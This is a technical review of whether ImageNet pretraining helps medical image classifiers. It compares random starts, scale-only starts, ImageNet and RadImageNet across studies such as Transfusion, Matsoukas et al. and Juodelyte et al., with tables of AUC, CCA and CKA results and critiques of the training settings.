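| Part of ResNet50 | CCA similarity, both from ImageNet | CCA similarity, different random starts |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 |
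| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 |
| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 |

Pairs of networks that started from the same ImageNet weights were much more alike in the first layer than pairs that started from different random weights, but hardly more alike by the last block. Only the ImageNet pairs shared a starting point, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to ImageNet and how much to starting from the same weights.

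The lowest layer of a large network barely changes during training, whatever its initial weights. Raghu and colleagues found that how similar the first layers of two ResNet50s were before training strongly predicted how similar they were afterwards (R² of 0.75 and 0.84 in two sets of comparisons). This held even when both networks started with random weights and so had no useful features to preserve. In pictures, ResNet50's first-layer filters still looked much like their initial values after training on retinal images, whether those were ImageNet's stripes or random noise. CBR-Small's filters changed far more, and training erased some of the pretrained stripes.

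A pretrained layer that stays the same during training isn't necessarily useful, so Raghu and colleagues compared how close each layer stayed to its starting point in pretrained and randomly initialized networks. The pretrained networks stayed clearly closer only in about the lowest two layers, or the lowest two stages of ResNet50. They concluded that meaningful feature reuse is mostly limited to these lowest layers.

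CCA has weaknesses as a measure of reuse. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that it gives weak patterns in a layer as much weight as strong ones. Morcos and colleagues note that the unweighted average of CCA correlations underestimates similarity because it includes many directions that the network doesn't need. Similarity also doesn't show that a feature contributes to the diagnosis. Across seven medical datasets, Juodelyte and colleagues found that networks whose layers stayed closer to their pretrained state did not gain more AUC from pretraining.

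### Random weights at the right scale

If features survive only near the bottom, something else may explain why pretrained networks learn faster. Raghu and colleagues suspected the size of the weights, which affects how strongly signals and corrections pass through each layer. They calculated the mean μ̃ and variance σ̃² of the pretrained weights in every layer, then drew new random weights for that layer from a normal distribution with the same two values:

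w ~ N(μ̃, σ̃²).

The result has ImageNet's scale but none of its edge detectors or dog faces. For ResNet50 on retinal images, it gave these AUCs:

| Training images | Ordinary random start | Pretrained scale only | Full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

At 10,000 images, full pretraining added 1.5 points and scale alone added 1.1, or nearly three quarters of the gain. The patterns the network had learned accounted for the other 0.4 points. Scale is only two numbers per layer, which can't describe a vase or a leopard, so most of the benefit in this case could not have carried label bias.

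The three-quarters figure is unreliable, though. Scale supplied half of the gain with 50,000 training images and none with 100,000. Raghu and colleagues do not report how much these scores varied between runs, and they give no scale-only score for 5,000 images, where pretraining helped most.

The effect on speed is better supported. Starting from random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones made ResNet50 learn faster on the retinal images and on four of the five chest conditions, all except an enlarged heart. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer worked about as well, so only their general size seems to have mattered. The benefit was smaller in the CBR networks, which have far fewer layers. Copying ImageNet's batch normalisation values as well made training slower than resetting them, probably because photographs and medical images differ in brightness and contrast.

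### Copying only part of the network

Raghu and colleagues next copied the pretrained weights up to a chosen layer, randomly initialized the layers above it, and trained the whole network on retinal images. They counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91. Copying the first layer reduced the number of steps more than adding any later block did, even though each block contained many layers. The reductions became smaller towards the top of the network.

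Faster training doesn't necessarily mean higher final accuracy, however. With 5,000 images, ResNet50 scored 92.2 from a random start, 92.9 with pretrained weights in only the first layer, and 94.6 with pretrained weights throughout. The first layer therefore supplied 0.7 of the 2.4-point gain. The other 1.7 points came from the higher layers, but this experiment doesn't show whether the features in those layers or the scale of their weights was responsible.

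A redesigned network supports the view that pretraining matters less in the upper layers. Raghu and colleagues kept the pretrained weights up to the second block, halved the number of channels in the third and fourth, and gave those two blocks random starting weights. This slimmer network learned as fast and performed as well as the fully pretrained one. Without any pretrained weights, it learned much more slowly.

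For the first layer, they could even do without photographs. Many of its pretrained filters resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. A simple formula produces them:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ)).

Here σ sets the size of the patch, f sets the spacing of the stripes, and θ sets their angle. Raghu and colleagues generated a set of these filters in grey, copied each across the three colour channels, and matched their overall strength to that of the ImageNet filters. Networks that started with these filters and random weights everywhere else learned as fast as networks with a pretrained first layer. The first-layer features learned from ImageNet are evidently so generic that their benefit doesn't depend on the labels or the photographs.

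Another test froze the lower layers and trained only those above them. Frozen ImageNet layers worked much better than frozen random ones on retinal images, with a smaller advantage on chest X-rays, so the pretrained features did contain useful information. But on these datasets the network could learn the upper layers without ImageNet, since starting them from pretrained rather than random weights made little difference.

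### Do medical networks learn different filters?

If medical scans needed different filters from everyday photos, training on scans would have to replace much of what ImageNet provides. *Transfusion* shows filters from only the first layer of two network designs. For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected over 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 trained networks, including medical ones.

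They first divided each filter by its largest weight, so that only its pattern counted. A standard decomposition then gave nine basic patterns, from which any 3-by-3 filter can be built by adding them in the right amounts. For each basic pattern i, they recorded how often each amount occurred in two groups of networks, as distributions P_i and Q_i. The distance between the groups is

D = Σ_i a_i [KL(P_i‖Q_i) + KL(Q_i‖P_i)],

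where a_i is the share of the variation that pattern i explains. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all the amounts, and is zero when the distributions are identical.

Networks trained on most kinds of images had similar filters, but the filter distributions of medical networks had sharp spikes. *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), a follow-up on 16 medical networks, traced the spikes to particular designs. Three brain-scan networks with an unusual architecture, CompNet, had layers whose filters contained only two values. In one ResNet50 trained on large chest X-rays, about 99% of the filters were close to zero. Standard DenseNet121 networks had only slightly different filters after training on chest X-rays than after training on ImageNet. The clearest outlier among them was also trained on chest X-rays,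 from a pneumonia dataset.

Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison establishes that medical images don't require a new set of basic patterns, but it is too limited to support their conclusion that any large, varied set of images should work for pretraining. The distributions show which small patterns a network uses but not how it connects them, and a dog-face detector could combine the same edges and spots as a tumour detector. The method also leaves out ResNet50's 7-by-7 first-layer filters and the many 1-by-1 filters that combine its channels.

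### What is left of the classes

Label bias should be strongest in the late layers, which are also the ones medical training changes most. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure this change in ResNet50 on CheXpert. Kornblith and colleagues had proposed CKA as a replacement for CCA. It measures how similar each network's representations are for every pair of images, then compares the two sets of similarities. Unlike CCA, it gives more weight to the strongest patterns in a layer.

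| Part of ResNet50 | CKA, fine-tuned and original ImageNet network | CKA, two fine-tuned networks | CKA, two networks with random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Block 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Block 2 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.0004 |
| Block 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.0004 |
| Block 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

After fine-tuning, the last block resembled its ImageNet version about as little as the last blocks of two unrelated networks resembled each other. This is strong evidence that full fine-tuning on a large dataset leaves little class-specific content there. But the middle of the network kept more of its ImageNet features than *Transfusion* suggests. Two fine-tuned networks also resembled each other more than either resembled the original, and they tended to make the same mistakes. Pretraining can therefore lead a network to learn particular new features even where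 the old ones are gone, and a label bias could in principle affect the network this way.

The lowest layers survive, but labels seem to have little influence on them. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with either correct or random labels. The early layers were equally similar across networks whichever labels they had learned, and similarity depended on the labels only in the later layers. If random labels produce much the same early features, everyday labels such as "vase" and "leopard" are unlikely to have distorted those features much.

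A more recent experiment by Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), reported in *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, complicates the argument about the late layers. They fine-tuned transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, on five small medical datasets. They then used a nearest-neighbour test, like that of Huh and colleagues, to see whether the networks could still sort ImageNet photographs. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet's labels was still right about 72% of the time after training on skin lesions, although the CKA similarity to its original features had fallen below 0.4. After training on chest X-rays it was right 41% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

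So features can change a lot by these measures and still separate the old classes. This weakens any argument based on low similarity alone, including the one about ResNet50's last block. But Zu and colleagues trained on at most about 10,000 images, where *Transfusion* used hundreds of thousands, and a transformer may forget differently from a convolutional network. A network may also still be able to sort photographs without their categories interfering with its diagnoses. The label-pretrained transformer classified the medical images better than two others pretrained without ImageNet's labels, which had forgotten far more of the classes. The three had also learned from different images, so the better result can't be attributed to the labels, but the first transformer's remaining knowledge of classes such as vases and leopards did no obvious harm.

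## When does ImageNet pretraining beat a random start, and by how much?

A convolutional network gains little from ImageNet pretraining when it can learn from hundreds of thousands of labelled scans, and usually gains much more when it has only a few thousand. Transformers gain in both cases. Raghu and colleagues based their finding of small gains mainly on two very large datasets. Matsoukas and colleagues extended the comparison to five kinds of image and found much larger gains on some.

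### Gains on five kinds of image

Matsoukas and colleagues trained four networks with 22 to 29 million weights each (ResNet50, Inception-v3 and two transformers). They trained each network five times from each of three starts: the ImageNet weights, ordinary random weights, and the scale-only start from *Transfusion*, which uses random weights at the pretrained scale.

For diabetic eye disease, which has five grades of severity, they scored the networks by quadratic kappa:

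κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij.

O_ij is the number of images of true grade i that the network puts in grade j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. A mistake of two grades therefore costs four times as much as a mistake of one. Chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Images | Number | Measure | Random start | Scale only | Pretrained | Gain over random |
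|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, diabetic eye disease | 3,662 | Kappa | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.043 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | AUC | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.038 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | Recall | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.004 |
| Lymph-node slides | 327,680 | AUC | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.012 |

On mammograms, pretraining raised the AUC from 0.919 to 0.957, removing nearly half of the gap between the random start's score and a perfect score of 1. On chest X-rays, it removed about 2% of the gap. The gain on slides is uncertain because the scores from the random start had a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs.

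### Learned features or the scale of the weights?

The scale-only start lets us split each gain into the effect of the weights' scale and the effect of the learned patterns. For skin lesions, pretraining raised recall by 0.131, from 0.664 to 0.795. Copying only the scale of the weights lowered recall by 0.029, to 0.635, and adding the learned patterns then raised it by 0.160, so the entire gain came from the patterns.

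The same subtraction gives a different result for the slides, where scale accounted for 0.011 of the 0.012 gain. It accounted for 0.014 of 0.038 on mammograms and only 0.003 of 0.043 on retinal images. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that networks reuse ImageNet features in nearly all cases where pretraining helps substantially, and that scale matters most where pretraining helps little.

They also copied the pretrained weights up to a chosen layer and used the scale-only start for the layers above it. On the smaller datasets, the convolutional networks improved roughly in proportion to the number of layers copied. This is some evidence against the label-bias argument, because copying the late layers helped even though they should be the most biased towards ImageNet's classes. On the two large datasets, the number of layers copied made almost no difference.

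### Distance from photographs, or size of the dataset?

To measure the domain gap, Matsoukas and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An Inception network trained on ImageNet converts every image in two datasets into a list of features. Each dataset then has an average list, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

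where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If photographs had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and scans had 5 and 2, the FID would be 4 + 1 = 5.

Skin lesions were the closest to ImageNet, with an FID of 141, followed by mammograms (155), retinal images (160), chest X-rays (181) and lymph-node slides (202). Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps more when the medical dataset is small and when it is close to ImageNet. But the two most distant datasets are also the two largest, so the comparison can't separate these effects. Chest X-rays might gain little because they look unlike photographs, or because 224,316 of them are enough to learn from without pretraining.

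The evidence is stronger for the effect of dataset size than for the effect of distance from ImageNet. When Raghu and colleagues increased only the number of retinal images, ResNet50's gain from pretraining nearly vanished. The evidence for distance is mainly that, of the three smaller datasets, pretraining helped most on skin lesions even though that dataset was the largest, but the three were scored on different scales.

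FID is also a questionable measure of distance here. Grey mammograms have a lower FID to ImageNet than colour photographs of the retina do. Because FID compares features from an ImageNet classifier, it can miss differences that the classifier has learned to ignore. Matsoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be imperfect.

### Transformers gain far more

The two transformers were DeiT-S, which can combine patches from anywhere in the image at every layer, and Swin-T, which combines nearby patches first. Their gains over a random start were mostly several times those of the convolutional networks:

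| Images | DeiT-S | Swin-T | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (kappa) | 0.210 | 0.217 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Mammograms (AUC) | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| Skin lesions (recall) | 0.248 | 0.236 | 0.090 | 0.131 |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Lymph-node slides (AUC) | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

DeiT-S has to learn that neighbouring pixels belong together, while ResNet50 has this built in because its convolutional filters cover small neighbourhoods. From a random start, DeiT-S scored 0.684 on the retinal images, far below ResNet50's 0.845. With pretraining, it scored 0.894 and slightly outperformed ResNet50.

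The scale of the weights can't explain this improvement. On chest X-rays, DeiT-S scored 0.740 from a random start, 0.734 with only the scale of the ImageNet weights, and 0.792 with the full weights. After the scale-only start, its layers mainly combined distant patches, whereas the pretrained network combined both nearby and distant ones. Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that even the largest public medical datasets have too few images for a plain transformer to learn to do both. Much of the benefit of pretraining may therefore be a general way of combining patches that has little to do with any particular class. In another test, the network's first five blocks did about as well as all twelve.

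### Which convolutional networks benefit?

Matsoukas and colleagues found that larger versions of the same network gained slightly more from pretraining. In *CheXtransfer*, by contrast, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) found that smaller networks tended to gain more (the rank correlation between size and gain was −0.72). They trained 16 convolutional networks on the CheXpert chest X-rays, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. Pretraining raised AUC by about 0.015 on average, and it raised the AUC of MobileNetV2, the smallest network, from 0.814 to 0.854.

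The two results are easier to reconcile if the gain from pretraining depends on the network's design. Ke and colleagues found that, within a family of similar networks, larger ones did not gain meaningfully more. Their smallest networks came mostly from the MobileNet and EfficientNet families, which an automated search had partly tailored to ImageNet, and these did badly when trained from random weights. The 16 networks scored between 0.814 and 0.866 without pretraining and between 0.853 and 0.866 with it, so pretraining mainly brought the weak designs up to the level of the others. Ke and colleagues also trained for only three passes through the data, which may be too few for some designs to learn from a random start.

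They then removed the final block from four pretrained networks before fine-tuning. None had a significant drop in AUC, even though ResNet18 became 4.2 times smaller. The layers closest to ImageNet's classes seem largely unnecessary for chest X-rays.

### More photographs and larger networks

ImageNet is small by current standards. Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, compared it with two larger collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 categories, and Google's JFT-300M, which has 300 million. Their largest network, R101x3, has 380 million weights. Some of the results, with AUC multiplied by 100:

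| Network and photographs | Skin conditions, accuracy | Chest X-rays, AUC | Mammograms, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50, ImageNet | 58.7% | 76.2 | 85.9 |
| R101x3, ImageNet | 62.0% | 76.9 | 86.8 |
| R101x3, ImageNet-21k | 64.0% | 77.2 | 87.1 |
| R101x3, JFT-300M | 64.0% | 77.4 | 87.1 |

Skin photographs benefited most, as in the comparison by Matsoukas and colleagues. Increasing the number of pretraining photographs from 14 million to 300 million hardly helped. The largest network with JFT weights needed 30% of the skin training data, 41% of the X-rays or 62% of the mammograms to match the standard ResNet50. But every network in the study was pretrained on photographs, so these figures are gains over ordinary ImageNet pretraining and can't be added to a gain over a random start.

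The differences were larger on images from other clinics. On chest X-rays from a second hospital, the standard ResNet50 scored 75.0 and the largest JFT network scored 76.9. A modified ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet had slightly beaten the standard version on the original hospital's images, but it scored 72.8 on the second hospital's.

Cherti and Jitsev (2021), in *Effect of Pre-Training Scale*, tested ImageNet-21k on more chest X-ray datasets. ImageNet-21k raised ResNet50's AUC from 75.5 to 81.0 on the NIH dataset of 112,000 X-rays and from 84.8 to 86.6 on CheXpert. A network with 928 million weights also improved, from 79.8 to 82.8 on NIH and from 86.8 to 87.8 on CheXpert. On a tuberculosis dataset of only 800 X-rays, ImageNet-21k helped ResNet50 but not the larger network, whose accuracy was 81.5% with ImageNet and 80.8% with ImageNet-21k. The standard deviations on this dataset were over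 two points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

In Cherti and Jitsev's study, the biggest network was tested on several large X-ray datasets, where pretraining on ImageNet-21k roughly matched or beat pretraining on up to 873,000 labelled X-rays. For tuberculosis, pretraining on X-rays was far better, with an accuracy of 90.9%. This study didn't include a random start either.

### Can longer training make up the difference?

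A network with random weights has to learn to detect edges and textures that a pretrained network already detects, so giving both the same short training favours the pretrained one. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) measured this on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, using average precision (AP), which measures how well a network finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them.

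After 180,000 training steps, a ResNet50 detector scored 36.8 from a random start and 40.3 with pretraining. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1. Even with 10,000 photographs, the randomly started network eventually reached 25.9, against 26.0 for the pretrained one. It did not catch up when trained on 3,500 photographs (9.3 against 16.0) or 1,000 (3.5 against 9.9). Tuning its settings for 1,000 photographs raised its score only to 5.4.

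These thresholds don't apply directly to medical images. A COCO photograph contains about seven labelled objects, so 10,000 photographs supply some 70,000 examples, whereas a scan often has a single label. He and colleagues also found that a random start never caught up on PASCAL, which has 15,000 photographs but fewer objects in each. A medical dataset of 10,000 images may therefore still be too small for a random start to catch up.

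*Automatic phantom test pattern classification through transfer learning with deep neural networks* (2020) compared random and ImageNet starts in a small experiment on images of phantoms, the test objects used to check scanners. After 600 training passes, the network with a random start came within about one percentage point of the one with ImageNet weights on ordinary test images, but it lost considerably more accuracy on an extreme test with misaligned objects. Similar scores on familiar images may therefore not mean that two networks are equally robust.

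### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find a benefit, including on some large datasets. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, report that pretraining raised accuracy by 5.2 points on retinal cross-sections and by 18.4 on grading diabetic eye disease. These averages aren't pure ImageNet gains, because the pretrained group included networks trained on retinal images and others with no random counterpart. Comparing each network with itself is more informative:

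| Task and number of images | Network | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal cross-sections, 24,000 | ViT-base | 88.0% | 96.9% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 143,669 | ViT-base | 41.8% | 65.8% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 143,669 | SwinV2-tiny | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Diabetic macular oedema, 2,264 | SwinV2-tiny | 79.0% | 99.2% |

All the networks in the table are transformers. ConvNeXtV2-tiny, a modern convolutional network, gained 4.2 points from pretraining on macular oedema and 7.5 on glaucoma. The glaucoma gain is surprising because that dataset has 114,381 images, and ResNet50 gained little from pretraining when the medical dataset was about that large. However, Isztl and colleagues ran each network once, reported its best validation score, and used almost no augmentation (random changes to the training images that discourage memorising). They tuned the learning rate for each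 network design, but not separately for pretrained and random starts. These choices make the size of the gain uncertain, and the lack of augmentation may hurt a random start most.

They attribute the smaller average gain on cross-sections to the lack of colour, but those images also left less room for improvement. Pretraining eliminated about 74% of ViT-base's errors on the grey cross-sections and 41% of its errors on diabetic eye disease, so by that measure the cross-sections benefited more.

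In October 2026, Kršul and colleagues reported significant gains over a random start for all five of their convolutional networks on chest CT, brain MRI and fracture X-rays. These datasets are smaller, with fewer than 5,000 training images each. Pretraining raised MobileNetV3's F1 score on brain scans from 0.81 to 0.99. On chest CT, the randomly started MobileNetV3 never exceeded 25% accuracy, which is chance level for four classes. The study used one learning rate throughout and stopped training after five passes through the training data without improvement, so some of these gaps reflect randomly started networks that barely began to learn.

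ImageNet weights also help networks that generate scans. Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, trained diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, on about 530,000 CT and MRI images. They used FID to measure how much the generated scans differed from real ones. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced FID by 21–34% in models that work directly on pixels and by 14% in one that works on compressed images. A start that matched only the statistics of the pretrained weights did not reproduce the benefit.

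Georgiou and colleagues found similar gains when they used measures based on scan features and on classifying disease instead of FID, which might favour ImageNet weights because it relies on a network trained on photographs. A measure of whether neighbouring patches had more similar features than distant ones predicted the quality of a model's images well, with an absolute correlation of 0.85, while how well the model's internal features separated classes did not. This suggests that spatial structure was the useful part of what the models inherited from pretraining, although it doesn't show whether the same is true of classifiers.

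### Does ImageNet pretraining ever do harm?

Matsoukas and colleagues tested 20 pairings of network and dataset, and Kršul and colleagues tested 15. In every pairing, networks pretrained on ImageNet had a higher average score than those started randomly, so any harm from ImageNet's categories did not outweigh the benefit of the rest of pretraining. Kršul and colleagues' method could detect harm, since some of their networks did significantly worse than a random start after pretraining on radiology images.

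In the apparent exceptions, a random start beats pretraining by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Ke and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.866 for Inception-v3 from a random start and 0.862 with pretraining, but the 95% confidence interval for the random start (0.851 to 0.880) includes both figures. In *CASS* (2022), which trains a convolutional network and a transformer together without labels, the transformer had an F1 score of 0.932 from a random start and 0.928 from ImageNet weights, with standard deviations over 0.02.

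Most flaws in these comparisons favour ImageNet, because training briefly and using the same settings for both networks put the random start at a disadvantage. Better controls reduce the benefit of pretraining, sometimes to almost nothing, but they haven't shown it doing clearly worse than a random start on medical images. The clearest case of it doing worse comes from everyday photographs. When He and colleagues counted only boxes that closely fitted their objects, the random start finished about one point of average precision (AP) ahead. They suggest that learning to name objects teaches a network little about their exact position.

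As Matsoukas and colleagues copied more pretrained layers into medical transformers, the networks' features became much better at grouping images by diagnosis, then levelled off and in some cases got slightly worse. They suggest that features from the later layers carry biases that may come from the pretraining task.

A gain over a random start is the benefit of pretraining minus the harm from any bias. ResNet50's gain of 0.131 on skin lesions could be a benefit of 0.131 with no bias, or a benefit of 0.161 reduced by 0.030 because of bias. These comparisons are therefore evidence against a label bias large enough to cancel the benefit, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

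## Did a radiology version of ImageNet do better?

RadImageNet is a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images intended as a radiology version of ImageNet. Networks pretrained on it outperform ImageNet networks on some tasks when their layers stay frozen, but after full fine-tuning, ImageNet networks have usually matched or beaten them. The first study to compare the two reported higher scores for RadImageNet on all eight tasks it tested. Much of the disagreement since then comes from differences in how the studies trained their networks.

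### The original result

For *RadImageNet*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected 1.35 million images of 131,872 patients from one outpatient radiology centre. While reading scans between 2005 and 2020, the centre's radiologists had marked the images that best showed each finding. Mei and colleagues grouped these findings into 165 labels. They also added every image from 8,528 normal examinations, and these images make up about a fifth of the collection.

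They trained four convolutional designs on RadImageNet from random weights and compared each with the same design pretrained on ImageNet. The last column gives the difference in AUC multiplied by 100, with its 95% confidence interval:

| Task | Images | ImageNet AUC | RadImageNet AUC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 349 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 9.4 (2.6 to 16.2) |
| Breast lesions, ultrasound | 780 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.7) |
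| Knee ligament tears, MRI | 1,021 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 4.8 (1.7 to 8.8) |
| Meniscus tears, MRI | 4,201 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1) |
| COVID-19 or not, CT | 9,050 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 6.1 (2.2 to 10.0) |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 26,684 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.9 (−0.2 to 4.0) |
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia, CT | 58,766 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.7 (−1.4 to 4.7) |
| Bleeding in the head, CT | 573,614 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.9 (−1.7 to 3.4) |

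Four of the eight intervals include zero, so those gains could be due to chance. RadImageNet only partly covers three of the four tasks, because it has no breast images, plain X-rays or CT scans of the head.

Mei and colleagues nevertheless report a p-value below 0.001 for every task. Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification*, object that this is inconsistent, because a 95% interval that includes zero implies a p-value above 0.05 when both come from the same test. Mei and colleagues attribute both to the DeLong test, a standard way of comparing two AUCs, but Frees and colleagues suspect that the intervals were calculated differently. The intervals are the safer guide because they at least show how large or small each gain could be.

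Mei and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most affected each network's answer and compared them with the lesions' true outlines. The Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.29 for thyroid nodules and from 0.14 to 0.16 for breast lesions. The paper's most striking figure, a 64.6% improvement in locating thyroid nodules, is a relative gain, and even the better maps overlapped poorly with the lesions.

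### What the averages measure

Mei and colleagues trained each of four networks in six ways for every task. They fine-tuned all the layers at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, and they trained only a new output layer, or only the top ten layers, each at rates of 0.01 and 0.001. Every AUC in the table is an average over these 24 settings. Sixteen of the settings kept all or most of the pretrained layers frozen, so the averages largely measure how well the features work without adaptation.

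Such an average can show a gain that doesn't exist under the best training method. Suppose RadImageNet and ImageNet tied in the eight settings with full fine-tuning, and RadImageNet led by six points in the other sixteen. The average gain would be (8 × 0 + 16 × 6)/24 = 4 points, the same as the reported gain on breast ultrasound. Mei and colleagues found that fine-tuning all the layers consistently worked best, so a team building a real classifier would have little reason to use the other sixteen settings.

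Averaging results across settings has some merit, because it prevents researchers from picking the settings that favour their own dataset. It also shows how much poor settings reduce performance. On breast ultrasound, the standard deviation across settings was 0.10 for ImageNet and 0.05 for RadImageNet. A team that can't tune its settings might therefore be safer with RadImageNet, even if both perform equally well after careful tuning.

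Linear probes measure frozen features more directly. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI*, used them on the four smallest datasets from the original study, with ResNet50 as the network for both sources:

| Task | ImageNet AUC | RadImageNet AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Knee ligament tears | 0.889 | 0.955 |
| Meniscus tears | 0.865 | 0.940 |
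| Breast lesions | 0.910 | 0.924 |
| Thyroid nodules | 0.752 | 0.684 |

RadImageNet's advantage is clear only for the knee, which is one of the body parts in its training images. Those images also include the thyroid, but ImageNet scored higher there. That difference means little because the AUC varied so much between test groups. The knee results fit the label-bias argument, but the domain gap could also explain them.

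### A replication with slower, longer training

Juodelyte and colleagues repeated part of the original study with ResNet50. They reused its breast, thyroid and knee datasets and added four others. Their learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of the lowest rate in the original study, and they allowed up to 200 passes through the data instead of 30. They fine-tuned every network fully, in some runs from the start and in others after first training the new output layer alone. The table gives the better of the two results for each pretrained network, as AUC multiplied by 100 with its standard deviation:

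| Task | Random start | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 64.3 ± 7.8 | 67.8 ± 6.2 | 63.7 ± 5.1 |
| Breast lesions, ultrasound | 85.2 ± 1.4 | 95.1 ± 3.6 | 91.0 ± 5.2 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 97.9 ± 0.6 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 68.3 ± 4.4 | 77.3 ± 1.0 | 74.3 ± 2.0 |
| Knee injuries, MRI | 93.2 ± 1.6 | 97.1 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 0.7 |
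| Skin lesions | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 97.6 ± 0.3 | 96.2 ± 0.4 |
| Lymph-node slides | 83.2 ± 1.1 | 94.4 ± 0.6 | 89.7 ± 0.8 |

Networks pretrained on ImageNet scored highest on six of the seven tasks, all except the knee. Their lead was clearest on skin lesions and lymph-node slides, which are colour images unlike anything in RadImageNet. Among the five radiology tasks, the chest and knee results were nearly tied, and the thyroid and breast ultrasound gaps were within the variation between test groups. The replication is therefore good evidence that RadImageNet has no general advantage, but weaker evidence that ImageNet is better for radiology.

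The training method may also have favoured ImageNet. Training the output layer before the rest of the network raised ImageNet's score on all seven tasks but lowered RadImageNet's on five. Juodelyte and colleagues recommend higher learning rates and more training for RadImageNet than for ImageNet, yet they used the same low rate for both.

### Different features, similar mistakes

Juodelyte and colleagues also used CCA to compare the two networks' features layer by layer. After fine-tuning on the same medical images, the networks were less similar than before, and less similar than two networks with random weights. The researchers had expected fine-tuning to make them more alike. The RadImageNet network changed more during fine-tuning than the ImageNet one.

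The ImageNet network's first-layer filters looked like sharp stripes, while the RadImageNet network's were fuzzier, perhaps because scans contain fewer straight edges and right angles than photographs of everyday objects. These filters changed little during fine-tuning, yet the two networks performed similarly on most tasks. Sharp edge detectors may therefore matter less for scans than they seem to.

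The networks also tended to make mistakes on the same images. Juodelyte and colleagues counted how often both were right or both were wrong. If two networks have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make mistakes independently, they should agree in this sense with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

For two networks that are each right 90% of the time, the formula predicts an agreement rate of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The fine-tuned networks agreed more often than the formula predicts.

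Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that both networks may have learned the same misleading cues. But agreement would also be high if some images were harder than others. Suppose two networks always classify the easy 80% of images correctly and guess independently on the other 20%. Each is 90% accurate, and they agree on 90% of images, because they agree on all the easy ones and half of the hard ones. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the networks use the same evidence. Two networks with equal AUCs could still differ in how much they rely on shortcuts, cues that have nothing to do with the disease.

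### How the settings change the winner

The thyroid data show how easily the ranking can change. Mei and colleagues had used 349 of the 480 available images. Juodelyte and colleagues trained ResNet50 on both versions of the dataset, once with settings from the original study and once with their own:

| Thyroid images | Learning rate and maximum passes | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 0.0001, 30 passes | 81.7 ± 5.5 | 85.4 ± 4.7 |
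| 349 | 0.00001, 200 passes | 87.6 ± 4.1 | 85.9 ± 3.6 |
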